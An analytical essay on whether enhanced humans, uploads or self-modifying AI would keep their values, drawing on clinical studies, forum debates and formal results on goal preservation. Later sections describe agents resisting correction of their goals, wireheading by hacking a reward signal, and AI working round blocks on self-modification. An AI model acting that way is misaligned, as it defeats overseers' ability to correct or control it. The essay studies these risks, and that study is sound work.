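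A better reply is that people can sometimes learn to speak or move again after a severe brain injury, as other regions take over the work. The brain might adapt in the same way to a slightly larger frontal cortex, if surgeons enlarged it slowly and waited a few years before changing anything else. But these are recoveries of ability, and doctors judge them mainly by what the patient can do. Damage to the frontal lobes can change how someone treats other people while leaving their intelligence test scores almost intact. Evidence that abilities recover therefore doesn't show that values would survive enhancement.

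Other readers argued that evolution had to economise on resources that are now plentiful. Nick Bostrom had raised the case of drugs that improve memory by increasing acetylcholine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other. If more acetylcholine is better, why doesn't the brain make more? Making more may use too many calories, in which case the drug would have little downside now that food is plentiful. But the brain might instead be conserving a limited capacity for memories, or forgetting details that would get in the way. Plentiful food answers the question only if food was the real constraint, which is often hard to establish.

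Robin Hanson suggested avoiding the problem of proportions by adding neurons everywhere in the same ratio, or by speeding up every part of the brain equally. Neither change would produce the imbalance that Deacon sees in Williams syndrome. Another reader pointed out that speeding up a brain is not entirely simple, because the brain has no single clock and learns partly from the time between events. An upload in a simulated world could avoid this trouble if the world sped up with it. But nobody has tried adding neurons everywhere. Hanson's proposal removes one reason to expect values to change, but there may be others.

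### Evidence from patients

Evolutionary arguments can show only that changes in motive are plausible. Medicine provides direct evidence, since doctors sometimes alter a patient's brain for one purpose and find that the patient starts to want new things.

Parkinson's disease gradually deprives the brain of dopamine, a chemical it needs to control movement. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which imitate it. The brain also uses dopamine to pursue rewards, and some patients on these drugs begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Psychiatrists call these problems impulse control disorders.

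The largest early study was DOMINION, which covered 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, a drug manufacturer supported the study, and the researchers randomly selected patients from scheduled visits to specialist clinics and interviewed them about their current behaviour. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues presented the results, which the medical news site MDedge reported.

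| Disorder | On dopamine agonists | Not on them | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% | 2.53 |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% | 3.34 |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% | 2.59 |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% | 2.15 |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% | 2.72 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of having the disorder in the two groups. About ten more patients per 100 had a disorder among those on the drugs than among those not on them.

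DOMINION recorded each patient only once, so it can't show by itself that the drugs caused the disorders. Doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who may be more impulsive anyway. Later studies give stronger evidence that the drugs are a cause. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4% against 6.9%, and age at diagnosis made little difference. Over two years, the problems became more common among those who took agonists. A Spanish study of 613 patients, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, linked higher doses to higher risk.

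Parkinson's disease itself could still be partly responsible. However, doctors also prescribe dopamine agonists for some hormonal disorders, and *Increased prevalence of impulse control disorder symptoms in endocrine diseases* (Beccuti, Guaraldi and colleagues, 2020) reports raised rates of the same symptoms in those patients.

A single interview also misses people who had a problem earlier or will develop one later. According to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought*, Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed 411 patients, many of them on agonists, for up to five years. About 45% developed an impulse control disorder at some point. The risk rose with dose and length of treatment, and the disorders gradually cleared up after patients stopped taking the drugs. Rates also depend on how researchers ask. In a Brazilian study of 90 patients,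 *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* (2026), 46.6% reported symptoms on a short questionnaire, but reporting a symptom falls well short of a diagnosis.

The delay supports Yudkowsky's worry about madness that takes time to appear. Someone who tested an agonist on a copy of a patient for a month could easily miss a compulsion that started in the third year. In the Spanish study, the disorders were more common in patients who already had an impulsive personality, so a change that tests safe on one mind may not be safe for another.

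It is less clear that the drugs change values. Many compulsive gamblers would choose, on reflection, to stop. A patient like this has a strong new desire, but she may still care about her savings and her family as much as before. If she came to think that gambling was a fine way to live and that her family should put up with it, her values would have changed. The studies count behaviour and symptoms, so we can't tell from them how often values change.

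They also can't give a general rate for enhancements. These patients were ill, and they took a drug that acts directly on the brain's response to rewards. Researchers studied it because patients were getting into trouble, and many other drugs act on the brain without causing gambling problems. The evidence suggests that an imprecise change to the brain systems behind motivation can alter what people want, sometimes in a large share of them and sometimes after years. This supports the second premise for changes that affect motivation. It is weaker evidence about a change that affects only memory, for example, if such a change is possible.

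Deep brain stimulation is a more disputed case. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and a device under the skin sends electrical pulses through them to relieve tremor and stiffness. Some patients, or their families, say the treatment has changed the patient's personality. In 2004 doctors in the Netherlands described a 62-year-old man whom stimulation had made manic. They could find no setting that relieved his movement symptoms without making him manic. With the device off, he was clear-headed but severely disabled. They asked him in that state whether to turn it back on, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

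The man agreed to the change while unstimulated, so it wasn't value drift in the plainest sense. But he agreed so that he could move, which doesn't mean he approved of what he would want while manic. People who choose an enhancement for the ability it brings may likewise accept a change in their motives to get that ability.

Nobody knows how common such changes are. The ethicist Frederic Gilbert and colleagues searched more than 1,500 articles and found a growing number of claims that stimulation alters personality and identity, but very few first-hand studies to support them. They thought the debate had become a "bubble". Doctors usually reduce a patient's dopamine drugs after the operation, and the disease continues to progress, so a change of character might come from the stimulation, the lower dose or the disease. Gilbert and colleagues called for better ways to measure such changes rather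 than concluding that none occur, since a standard questionnaire could miss a change that is obvious to the patient's spouse.

### Whether drift corrects itself

If a single enhancement usually changes a person's values only a little, the danger of a long series of enhancements depends on how those changes add up. Vladimir Nesov discussed this question in a 2010 debate on the forum LessWrong over whether to put more effort into uploads or into designing a Friendly AI.

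Nesov argued that nobody can hold constant something they don't understand, so people who enhanced an upload would change its preferences without meaning to. The changed mind would have no reason to change back, because it would judge by its new preferences. The next accidental change would be unrelated to the first and as likely to add to it as to undo it. Drift would stop only when some later mind understood its preferences well enough to hold them constant, and by then they would no longer be the original ones.

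Mathematicians call this kind of process a random walk. Picture a mind's values as a point, and its drift as the distance from where the point began. Each modification moves the point one unit in a random direction, independently of the moves before it. Because moves partly cancel, the distance grows more slowly than the number of moves. On average, the squared distance equals the number of moves, so after n of them

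typical distance = √n

After 100 modifications the typical distance is 10, and after 10,000 it is 100.

Now suppose that just before each move, something removes a tenth of the deviation that has built up. If D is the typical distance, then each round multiplies D² by 0.9², or 0.81, and the new move adds 1. The distance stops growing when these balance:

D² = 0.81D² + 1

This gives D² = 1/0.19, or about 5.3, so D is about 2.3. It stays there after 10,000 modifications or a million. Even a weak correction that removes only a hundredth of the deviation each time holds the distance at about 7. The most important factor is whether there is any steady pull back towards the starting point.

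Real changes might tend to go in the same direction. For example, dopamine agonists push many patients towards the same few compulsions. If all 10,000 moves went the same way, the distance without correction would be 10,000. If correction removed a tenth of the distance each time, it would level off at 10.

Human minds today look more like the corrected case. The body returns many of its chemicals to roughly fixed levels. Friends, employers and courts push back against people whose behaviour changes for the worse. Every child's brain also grows from much the same genes, so a change in the parents' values reaches the child only through upbringing.

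Self-modification could weaken all of these. An edit to the brain might change the level to which the body returns. A very capable mind might not need anyone's approval, and an upload would not have to die and be replaced by someone who starts afresh. Another contributor to the 2010 debate hoped that a large and diverse society of uploads would correct any members who went badly wrong. That might work, but only if most members weren't drifting in the same direction and together remained stronger than the one they had to restrain.

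Nesov probably overstated the danger of small changes. A mind that has changed slightly still has nearly all of its old values, which may include a wish to stay as it was. If it notices the change, it has a reason to undo it, just as a patient who hates her new gambling has a reason to stop taking the drug. The argument is much stronger for changes that go unnoticed or that weaken the wish to go back. Nobody has measured how common those would be, so the probability of a random walk in values is unknown.

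### Whether a change in values is bad in itself

A reader of "Growing Up is Hard" objected that people's goals shift all the time without any modification, and that people are generally pleased with the result because their goals are better by their new standards. The reader asked why, if this is acceptable, we should worry when an enhancement changes someone's goals.

Someone's satisfaction with a change to their mind is weak evidence that the change was good, because almost any lasting change of values will satisfy the person who ends up with the new ones. A man who had his empathy removed might feel content, and another reader pointed out that someone who deleted his own intelligence wouldn't regret it either.

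But disapproving of a change beforehand doesn't prove much either. A man who grows up despising foreigners may come to like them after years of working alongside them, even though his younger self would have been appalled. Whether this counts as value drift depends on whether the younger man would have endorsed the change if he had known what the older one learned. If he would have, the change brought his life closer to what he already valued on reflection.

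The objection shows that not every change in values is bad, but it doesn't show that changes from enhancement would be harmless. The man who came to like foreigners had reasons he could explain to his younger self, while a patient who starts gambling because of a medication has none. Ordinary changes also stay within fairly narrow limits and leave people about as powerful as their neighbours.

Nesov and his main opponent spent much of the 2010 debate on what each meant by "preference". The opponent used the word in its everyday sense and was happy for his preferences to change, even those that guided his whole life. Nesov meant the complete set of goals that it would be best to give a very powerful AI, judged by a person's own standards after reflection. These goals also cover how the person's likes and wants should develop, so someone can outgrow old tastes without this preference changing.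 The opponent eventually proposed calling Nesov's idea "exact preference" and his own "complex preference".

With the labels in place, the two sides agreed on more than they had expected. Both accepted that any departure from a person's exact preference is bad, which is close to true by definition, and that what people say they want today only roughly expresses that preference. The opponent hoped enhancement would improve the expression. People would make themselves a little wiser, see their values a little more clearly, and use that understanding to guide the next change. This process also has a steady pull, but towards wherever reflection leads. Nesov's side replied that the first guess might be awful, and that each later mind would be guided by whatever the previous guess had left it with.

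They never settled whether exact preferences exist. The opponent doubted that anyone could find a fixed core through introspection, because introspection changes people, and because a person's preferences might support each other in a loop, with none more basic than the rest. If he was right, a mind has no single starting point from which to measure drift, and it might endorse several quite different futures on reflection. Drift would still be possible, since there would be many more futures it would never endorse, but it would be harder to recognise.

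Nesov thought that a fixed preference leaves plenty of room for moral progress. A computer program can surprise its author even though its code never changes, and similarly a person could spend a lifetime finding out what a constant set of values implies. His opponent saw no need to hold values constant, and thought that people could keep guiding their own progress as they always had. He granted that this offered no guarantee, but he would accept a small drift in values if the alternative was to wait for a perfect method while some other catastrophe arrived first. Nesov would not, because he believed that human values contain a great deal of detail and that losing even a small part of it could mean losing most of what makes the future worth having.

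## How much harm a small change in values could do

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the best-known case for Nesov's belief that losing a small part of human values could make the future lose most of its value. If the essay is right, the third premise, that a far more capable mind with changed values is likely to do great harm, could hold even when the change is slight.

### Losing one value

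Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human morality in detail. He imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but lacks boredom. It finds the single best experience available and replays it forever. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether anything real causes them, so it gets the feeling of helping a friend without helping anyone. A third mind places no value on conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this third mind is possible.

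Yudkowsky doesn't think every loss would be this destructive, only that more than one would be. His *In Praise of Boredom* ranks sympathy, boredom and consciousness highest, and suggests we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these few qualities. This view is milder than the demand, in the essay discussed above, that human values be inherited in detail, since such aliens might have no music and no sense of humour.

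Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind would not see its endless replay as pointless, because the replay is pointless only by the standard of the value the mind lacks. Any mind has to explore a little to find good options, but after that it can keep using the best one it has found. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of how humans evolved, and a mind without that want has no reason to add it.

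One reader of the essay compared human values to the chess computer Deep Blue, which judged positions by a formula with about 8,000 parts. If its engineers had lost the formula, they could have written another, because they knew the aim was to win. Another reader replied that human values are different. Evolution may have produced friendship because it helped our ancestors to have children, but people value their friends for their own sake, and a substitute that led to as many children would not make up for losing them.

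A harder objection is that no two people have exactly the same values. If every small difference were disastrous, a world arranged to suit your best friend would be nearly worthless to you, which is hard to believe. That world may still be good for you because friends mostly care about the same things and differ in how much they care about each.

### A changed weight and a missing value

Suppose a mind has 10 units of resources to divide between two goods, x and y, and its original values score the result as √(xy). An equal split gives the highest score, 5. If a modification changes the mind's values, it will divide the units according to the new ones. The last column shows how that division scores under the original values.

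| Change | Units of x | Units of y | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| x weighs twice as much as y | 6.67 | 3.33 | 4.71 |
| x weighs 10 times as much | 9.09 | 0.91 | 2.87 |
| x weighs 100 times as much | 9.90 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| y no longer counts | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the weight of x lowers the score by about 6%, while dropping y lowers it to zero. A large enough change in weight lowers the score nearly as much as dropping a value.

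The difference matters more when the modification also makes the mind powerful. With 10,000 units instead of 10, the mind that weighs x twice as heavily scores 4,714 by its original values, far more than the 5 it could reach before the change. The mind that dropped y still scores 0. So a person might reasonably accept an enhancement that slightly changed the weights, but no amount of extra power would make up for losing y.

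The formula assumes that no quantity of x can replace y. If the original values were x + y, dropping y would do no harm, because 10 units of x would be worth as much as 5 of each. Yudkowsky's thesis depends on at least some human values behaving more like the product than the sum. People disagree about his examples, and one participant in a later discussion thought a future without boredom sounded like a pretty good outcome.

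### What happens to whatever a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a formal result about goals that leave out some values. It models a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each feature, but the features compete for limited resources.

In their main example, a company runs a system that recommends content. The designer cares about the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer gives the system a goal that includes only revenue and engagement. At first the designer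 gains, because the system can raise these two with little loss of diversity or well-being. Later it sacrifices more and more of both, and the designer ends up worse off than at the start.

The paper's first theorem shows that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature its goal omits will be at its lowest possible level. As long as anything remains above that level, the robot can trade it for slightly more of something its goal mentions, even if it has no dislike of diversity.

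The harm in the end state depends on how low the omitted features can go. In the example, the designer's best result is 5 of each of the four features, a total of 20. If no feature can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. Omitting half of the features the designer cares about therefore reduces the total by 29%, which is a serious loss but leaves most of the value.

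The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. Choose any level of utility, however low. If at least one omitted feature can fall far enough, the robot will eventually bring the person down to that level or below it, whichever features its goal mentions. This holds exactly when, for every number u, the set of states

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which here means closed and limited in extent. U(s) is the person's utility in state s, and C(s) ≤ 0 means that the available resources allow s. Roughly, anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction must reach a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce this. If a unit of x were always worth one unit of y and always cost the same, the robot could go on trading y for x forever without harming anyone, and the theorem would not apply.

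Some features can get much worse than others. A list of videos is least diverse when it repeats one video, but a person's well-being can fall far below that of someone who feels nothing, because people can suffer. So the theorem is most worrying for a mind that has stopped caring about suffering.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the robot's goal never changes and that it pursues the goal as far as it can. If the robot had to leave every feature omitted from its goal unchanged, any gain by its own standard could also be a gain for the person, though they accept that nobody knows how to impose such a rule across a large and partly unknown set of features. The theorem would not cover a mind that cared about everything its earlier self cared about, but in different proportions.

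### What a botched enhancement would change

A botched enhancement seems more likely to change the relative weight of values than to remove one completely. The dopamine agonists in the last section mostly strengthened desires that people already have. In the worked example, compulsive gambling would be more like adding a third good, z, that takes resources from x and y. If all three counted equally, each would get 3.33 units, and the score by the original values would fall from 5 to 3.33.

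However, human brains can apparently function with very little of some important values. People with psychopathy have little empathy or guilt, and some hold demanding jobs. Frontal lobe damage can also make a considerate person callous. An enhancement with a similar effect would be close to the bottom of the table, even if a trace of compassion remained.

We know very little about how likely that is. Nobody has enhanced a human mind far enough to find out, and the clinical studies cover only people with ordinary amounts of power. A man who cares a tenth as much about strangers as he used to may seem only a little cold, because laws and habits limit what he can do to them.

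More power could also make a small change in the weights of a mind's values matter less. If 100 units of resources were enough to satisfy each value completely, a mind with 10,000 units could satisfy them all, whatever their weights. The weights would still matter if one value had no upper limit and competed with the rest for every unit, and more power would not restore a missing value.

### Starting from a human mind

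Many people who worry about AI expect that if the designers of a superintelligence give it the right goals, the future will be about as good as it can be, and if they don't, everyone will die. The forum writer who proposed breeding cleverer uploads argued that intermediate outcomes, much worse than the best future but much better than extinction, would be more likely with a modified upload than with a designed superintelligence, because the upload would start with human values and might lose only some of them.

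The same writer thought that an upload was also slightly more likely to produce something worse than extinction, because human brains already have a capacity for malice. A reader thought "slightly" was far too weak, because modification could easily leave a mind that still wanted people around and enjoyed power or cruelty, but had lost its compassion. Such a mind would keep people alive, unlike the AI that turned the solar system into computing hardware, which had no further use for them. The writer replied that most pairs of goals don't oppose each other, so a powerful mind could satisfy several at once. The reader pointed out that this is no reassurance when the goals are empathy and sadism, which do oppose each other.

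Another participant was more optimistic and thought that even a murderous upload would get lonely and create simulated people for company. This would be reassuring only if the upload also cared how those people felt.

Human rulers have shown how much harm cruelty can do when little restrains it. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) examines four personality traits: a readiness to manipulate others, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Althaus and Baumann think Hitler, Mao and Stalin had several of these traits to an extreme degree. Hitler ordered that the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 be hanged with piano wire and that the hangings be filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, he watched the film repeatedly.

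Althaus and Baumann worry that a ruler like this could use uploading and advanced AI to make himself immortal and take control of the world, leaving nobody to restrain his sadism. They also think that a callous person is probably more dangerous with good self-control than if he is impulsive. An enhancement that improved only planning and self-control could therefore make such a person much more dangerous without changing his values.

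They acknowledge that their historical evidence is limited. Historians may look harder for cruelty in rulers who did great harm, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain more of the harm than personality does. They call the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to broader long-term risks "fairly weak". The dictators they discuss were also not decent people corrupted by an enhancement, so the cases show that a human mind can want others to suffer, but not how often a failed enhancement would produce such a mind.

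A human starting point may therefore make both partial success and deliberate cruelty more likely. Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how bad the worst outcomes are. If extinction counts as zero and a world of permanent torture is 100 times as bad as the best future is good, extinction is slightly better than a gamble with a 99% chance of the best future and a 1% chance of the torture. If the torture is only ten times as bad, the gamble is better.

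### Whether the argument condemns every generation

Robin Hanson thinks this kind of reasoning proves far too much. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On Hanson's reading, the book argues that we can learn little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is powerful, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. Hanson replies that our descendants will also change in ways we can't predict. If we divide them into a small group, "us", and a much more powerful group, "them", he argues, the same reasoning implies that "they" will kill "us", and so we ought to prevent any large group of changed descendants from existing.

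A change in values combined with greater power is evidently not enough to cause a disaster. Hardly anyone believes that their grandchildren will cause one by gaining power and holding different values. Middle-aged people today have far more power than their elderly parents and often disagree with them about religion, sex and work, yet most don't want to harm them.

Hanson thinks cultural change can be harmful. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, an interview about cultural drift, he says that people have greatly changed their values about work, family, death and international relations. He notes that the winners of each dispute celebrate the result, and asks how far we should trust them. He objects that those who fear changed values in AI should, to be consistent, fear them in people too.

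He also suspects that we can learn something about later wants from past training or evolution. When Hanson's essay reappeared on another forum, Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because animals evolved rough detectors for useful things such as energy-rich food, and a new food can set them off. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries this way. Both could be right, in which case engineers could foresee some of the ways a modified mind's wants would go wrong but miss others.

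One reader answered Hanson that most ways of putting iron together don't make a working engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it, but an engineer who understands the engine can still improve it. This analogy fits the argument about enhancement, which concerns changes made without understanding, but it doesn't explain why culture hasn't ruined us already, since nobody designs cultural change either. A better explanation is that culture works through experience, on brains that grow from much the same genes in every generation, and mostly changes the weights. People can give up their grandparents' religion and still feel boredom and sympathy, although slave-owning societies came close to removing sympathy for whole classes of people.

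Hanson had already answered the objection that AI values might change faster than human ones. He said that culture changes quickly too, and that clock time matters less than how much the creatures involved experience. He would be right if everyone sped up together, but an upload running at 1,000 times normal speed would live through a decade in less than four days, and its neighbours would barely have begun to notice that it was different. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that a person who revises a robot's goal at regular intervals is sure to benefit, provided that the robot wastes nothing and its goal includes the features she cares about most. The guarantee also requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with the time between revisions.

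A stronger reply is that the harm depends on how concentrated power is. If ten minds each control one of the 10 units, and one stops caring about y while the other nine split theirs equally, the totals are 5.5 of x and 4.5 of y, which score 4.97 by the original values. If a single mind controlled all ten units, the same loss would bring the score to 0. Even if five minds cared only about x and the other five only about y, the total would still be 5 of each. This assumes that the minds leave each other alone and don't all lose the same value. If all ten stopped caring about y, the score would again be 0.

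The absence of checks matters at least as much. Hanson expects that people may have a long time to react to AI behaviour and reward what they like. Societies deal with their own members this way, and when that fails, even the worst rulers eventually die, as Stalin and Mao did. An upload doesn't have to die, and one with most of the world's power could ignore complaints. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person can always replace the robot's goal or switch it off, but only on the assumption that the robot won't interfere.

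## Whether an agent would choose to keep its values

The last two sections mostly described values changing by accident. But a mind that modifies itself chooses its modifications, and has good reason to refuse any that would change what it wants.

Yudkowsky illustrates the reason by imagining that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him but leave his other values alone. As erratio explains in a LessWrong discussion, Gandhi refuses because his future self would do things that he now objects to. His future self might be content, but the present Gandhi makes the choice, and he hates killing and expects the pill to lead to it.

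The same reasoning applies to any agent that pursues a goal and can foresee the effects of changing itself. It judges the change by its present goals because it has no others to judge by. A version of itself with different goals would usually do less to achieve the present ones, so the agent keeps them. This tendency is called goal preservation. Designers don't have to build it in, because it follows from having a goal and planning ahead.

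An agent can sometimes have reason to change its values. erratio asks about a case in which only Gandhi can kill a researcher who is about to complete an unfriendly AI. If Gandhi wants as few people as possible to die, he might take the pill so that he can bring himself to kill the researcher. If his only goal is never to kill anyone himself, he will still refuse it.

### Omohundro's argument and its exceptions

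The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification, whatever their goals. His main example in a talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot. The robot could play better chess forever by improving its algorithms, but a mistake that subtly changed its goals would also do permanent damage. Omohundro therefore expects such a system to study itself closely before modifying itself, and to state its goals explicitly so that later versions will preserve them.

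He doubts that designers could stop a system like this from improving itself. They might block its access to its own code, or make it feel something like nausea at the thought of changing itself, but it would treat either measure as a problem to solve. It might build a separate agent to do the computing that it can't do itself.

Omohundro's talk allows three exceptions to goal preservation. One is that an agent could have an odd utility function that refers to itself. For example, if the function rewards the agent for the time its stored utility function equals zero, the agent does best by overwriting the stored function. Another is that an agent short of memory might delete parts of a very large utility function that it never expects to use.

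One exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is deterrence. An agent may gain nothing from revenge once a rival has attacked it, so the rival has little to fear. If the agent gives itself a desire for revenge and shows the rival the change, its threat to retaliate becomes believable. However, if the rival attacks anyway, the agent will accept losses for the sake of revenge that its earlier self would have thought pointless.

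*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later paper on Omohundro's website, adds that some agents in weak positions might change their goals. A very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a company's products. A defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

In each exception, the change serves the agent's present goals, so none of them contradicts the argument. The 2013 paper calls such situations rare and artificial. That seems right for the self-referring utility function, but poverty, defeat and threats are common wherever several agents compete. An agent is therefore most likely to keep its goals when nobody else can pressure it.

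### A series of small pills

An agent can refuse every large change to its values and still end up with very different ones. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi accepts, because with 99% of his reluctance left he would still be extremely peaceful, and he could give the money to charity. He would take five of these pills, because he is sure that at 95% he would still live by his ideals.

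But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95%. He cares slightly less about pacifism and thinks 90% would be fine. If each successive Gandhi is comfortable with a drop of five points and no more, they will keep taking pills until one of them is a murderer.

Alexander proposes committing in advance to an arbitrary limit. Gandhi could leave the things he treasures most with a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth pill. He needs the friend because at 95% he will want to move the limit.

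The slide also depends on each Gandhi failing to look ahead. Suppose every Gandhi can predict what the later ones will do. A Gandhi at 5% will go all the way to zero, since that is a drop of only five points. A Gandhi at 6% knows that one more pill would therefore lead to zero, a drop of six points, so he refuses it. Anyone between 7% and 11% can then safely go down to 6%, knowing he will stop there. By the same reasoning, 12%, 18% and every sixth point up to 96% are also stopping points. The original Gandhi takes four pills and stops at 96%, with $4 million and no need for the friend.

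The result depends on each Gandhi knowing exactly how all the later ones will choose. Real modifications don't come with known percentages for their effects, and a Gandhi who misjudged his successors by one percentage point could start the slide again.

### Three ways to judge a change

Everitt and colleagues worked out precisely what kind of foresight an agent needs. In their model, each action also selects the agent's next policy or utility function. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected value of

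u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …

Here h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the agent's histories at successive future steps, and u scores each one between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ is less than 1, so later steps count for less.

The formula is ambiguous in two ways for an agent that can edit itself. The utility function u could be the one the agent has now or the one it will have later. The agent could also predict its future actions from its present policy or from the policy it is about to adopt. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that resolve these ambiguities differently.

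- A **hedonistic agent** scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.
- An **ignorant agent** uses its present utility function, but it predicts the future as if it would go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A **realistic agent** uses its present utility function and takes into account how its modified self would act.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with "return 1", which gives full marks to everything. To see how each agent evaluates the offer, let γ be 0.9, so that full marks forever are worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Suppose that serious play earns an average of 0.6 per step and careless play earns 0.1. Counting from the step after the change, the agents calculate:

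| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of "return 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent accepts the change because its future self will give every position a perfect score. After that, it has no reason to play well. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, and it may resist anyone who tries to restore the old goal.

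The ignorant agent sees no difference because it wrongly expects to go on playing serious chess either way, so it might ruin itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues think designers are likely to build this kind of agent if they treat an agent as separate from its environment and therefore unable to affect itself.

The realistic agent refuses because its successor would play badly. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts acts equally well by the original utility function in every situation that actually arises. Suppose the agent considered a new policy that would act worse after some possible percept. In the model, every percept has some chance of occurring, so adopting that policy would lower the expected score. An optimal agent would therefore keep its old policy. The same reasoning applies at every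 later step.

The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar conclusion, but only for an agent that never modifies itself without a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues' result holds even if the agent chooses arbitrarily between equally good options.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" describes it as nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original goals. Such agents judge a change to themselves by their present values, and they can predict how their modified selves would act. These two conditions are the more useful part of the theorem, because an agent that fails either one may abandon its goals. A human considering an enhancement would meet the first condition but not the second, because nobody understands how brains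 hold values.

The theorem applies to bad goals as well as good ones. A sadistic dictator with good foresight would protect his sadism as carefully as Gandhi protects his pacifism. If designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intend it to learn its values gradually, it will want to stop learning. Yudkowsky and Soares recall in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to their book, that they looked for a way around this resistance and found the problem much deeper than they had expected.

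### Wireheading

In experiments, rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a lever to stimulate themselves and, according to Omohundro, refused food and sex. By analogy, writers on AI call it "wireheading" when an agent alters its own reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for tampering with the reward that comes in from outside, which leaves the agent itself unchanged. The chess agent that switches to "return 1" changes itself, so it doesn't fit their definition. Their theorem covers only changes to the agent, so it does not rule out wireheading. A realistic chess agent would refuse "return 1", but because its utility function is simply the reward it receives, it might hack the chess program to report a win after every move. It would then keep its goal without playing chess as its designer intended.

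Omohundro describes a chess-playing robot that counts its wins in a register, a small piece of memory. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it will increase the number directly instead of playing. Changing the number achieves nothing if the goal is to win actual games. Goal preservation doesn't help a designer who chose the wrong goal.

An upload might face the same choice about pleasure. An upload that valued only feeling good would turn its pleasure up to the maximum and leave it there if it could, but one that valued its children's happiness would have a reason to refuse, because it might stop caring for them. Most people value both, and most have moments of weakness. An alcoholic who drinks one evening can regret it the next morning, but an upload that removed its wish to do anything but feel pleasure might never undo the change.

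### Agents that make small mistakes

A realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorem always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it falls slightly short. They call an agent an ε-optimizer if its choices cost it at most ε in expected discounted utility, compared with the best available. Their theorem says that by step t, the expected loss from that point on can be as large as

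min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

They also construct agents that come close to this limit.

With γ = 0.9 again, the most an agent can achieve is 10. If ε is 0.01, the agent gives up at most 0.01 at the start, a thousandth of that maximum. The loss can grow to about 0.1 after 22 steps, about 1 after 44, and the whole 10 after 66.

The reason is discounting. Consider an agent that scores 1 at every step if it takes a good action and 0 if it takes a bad one. At each step it replaces its policy with a new one. The first 66 policies take the good action, and all the later ones take the bad action. Measured from the start, the later failures are so distant that they lower the agent's discounted total score by less than 0.01, so it counts as nearly perfect even though it fails at every step from step 67 on. An agent that has the same margin of error but can't modify itself doesn't deteriorate in this way.

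Other kinds of imperfection are less dangerous. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, slightly wrong beliefs or too little patience, and found that their losses don't grow over time. If an agent's utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2 in the example above, whether it has modified itself once or a thousand times. The agent pursues a slightly wrong goal, but it never changes that goal in a way that is worse by its own standard.

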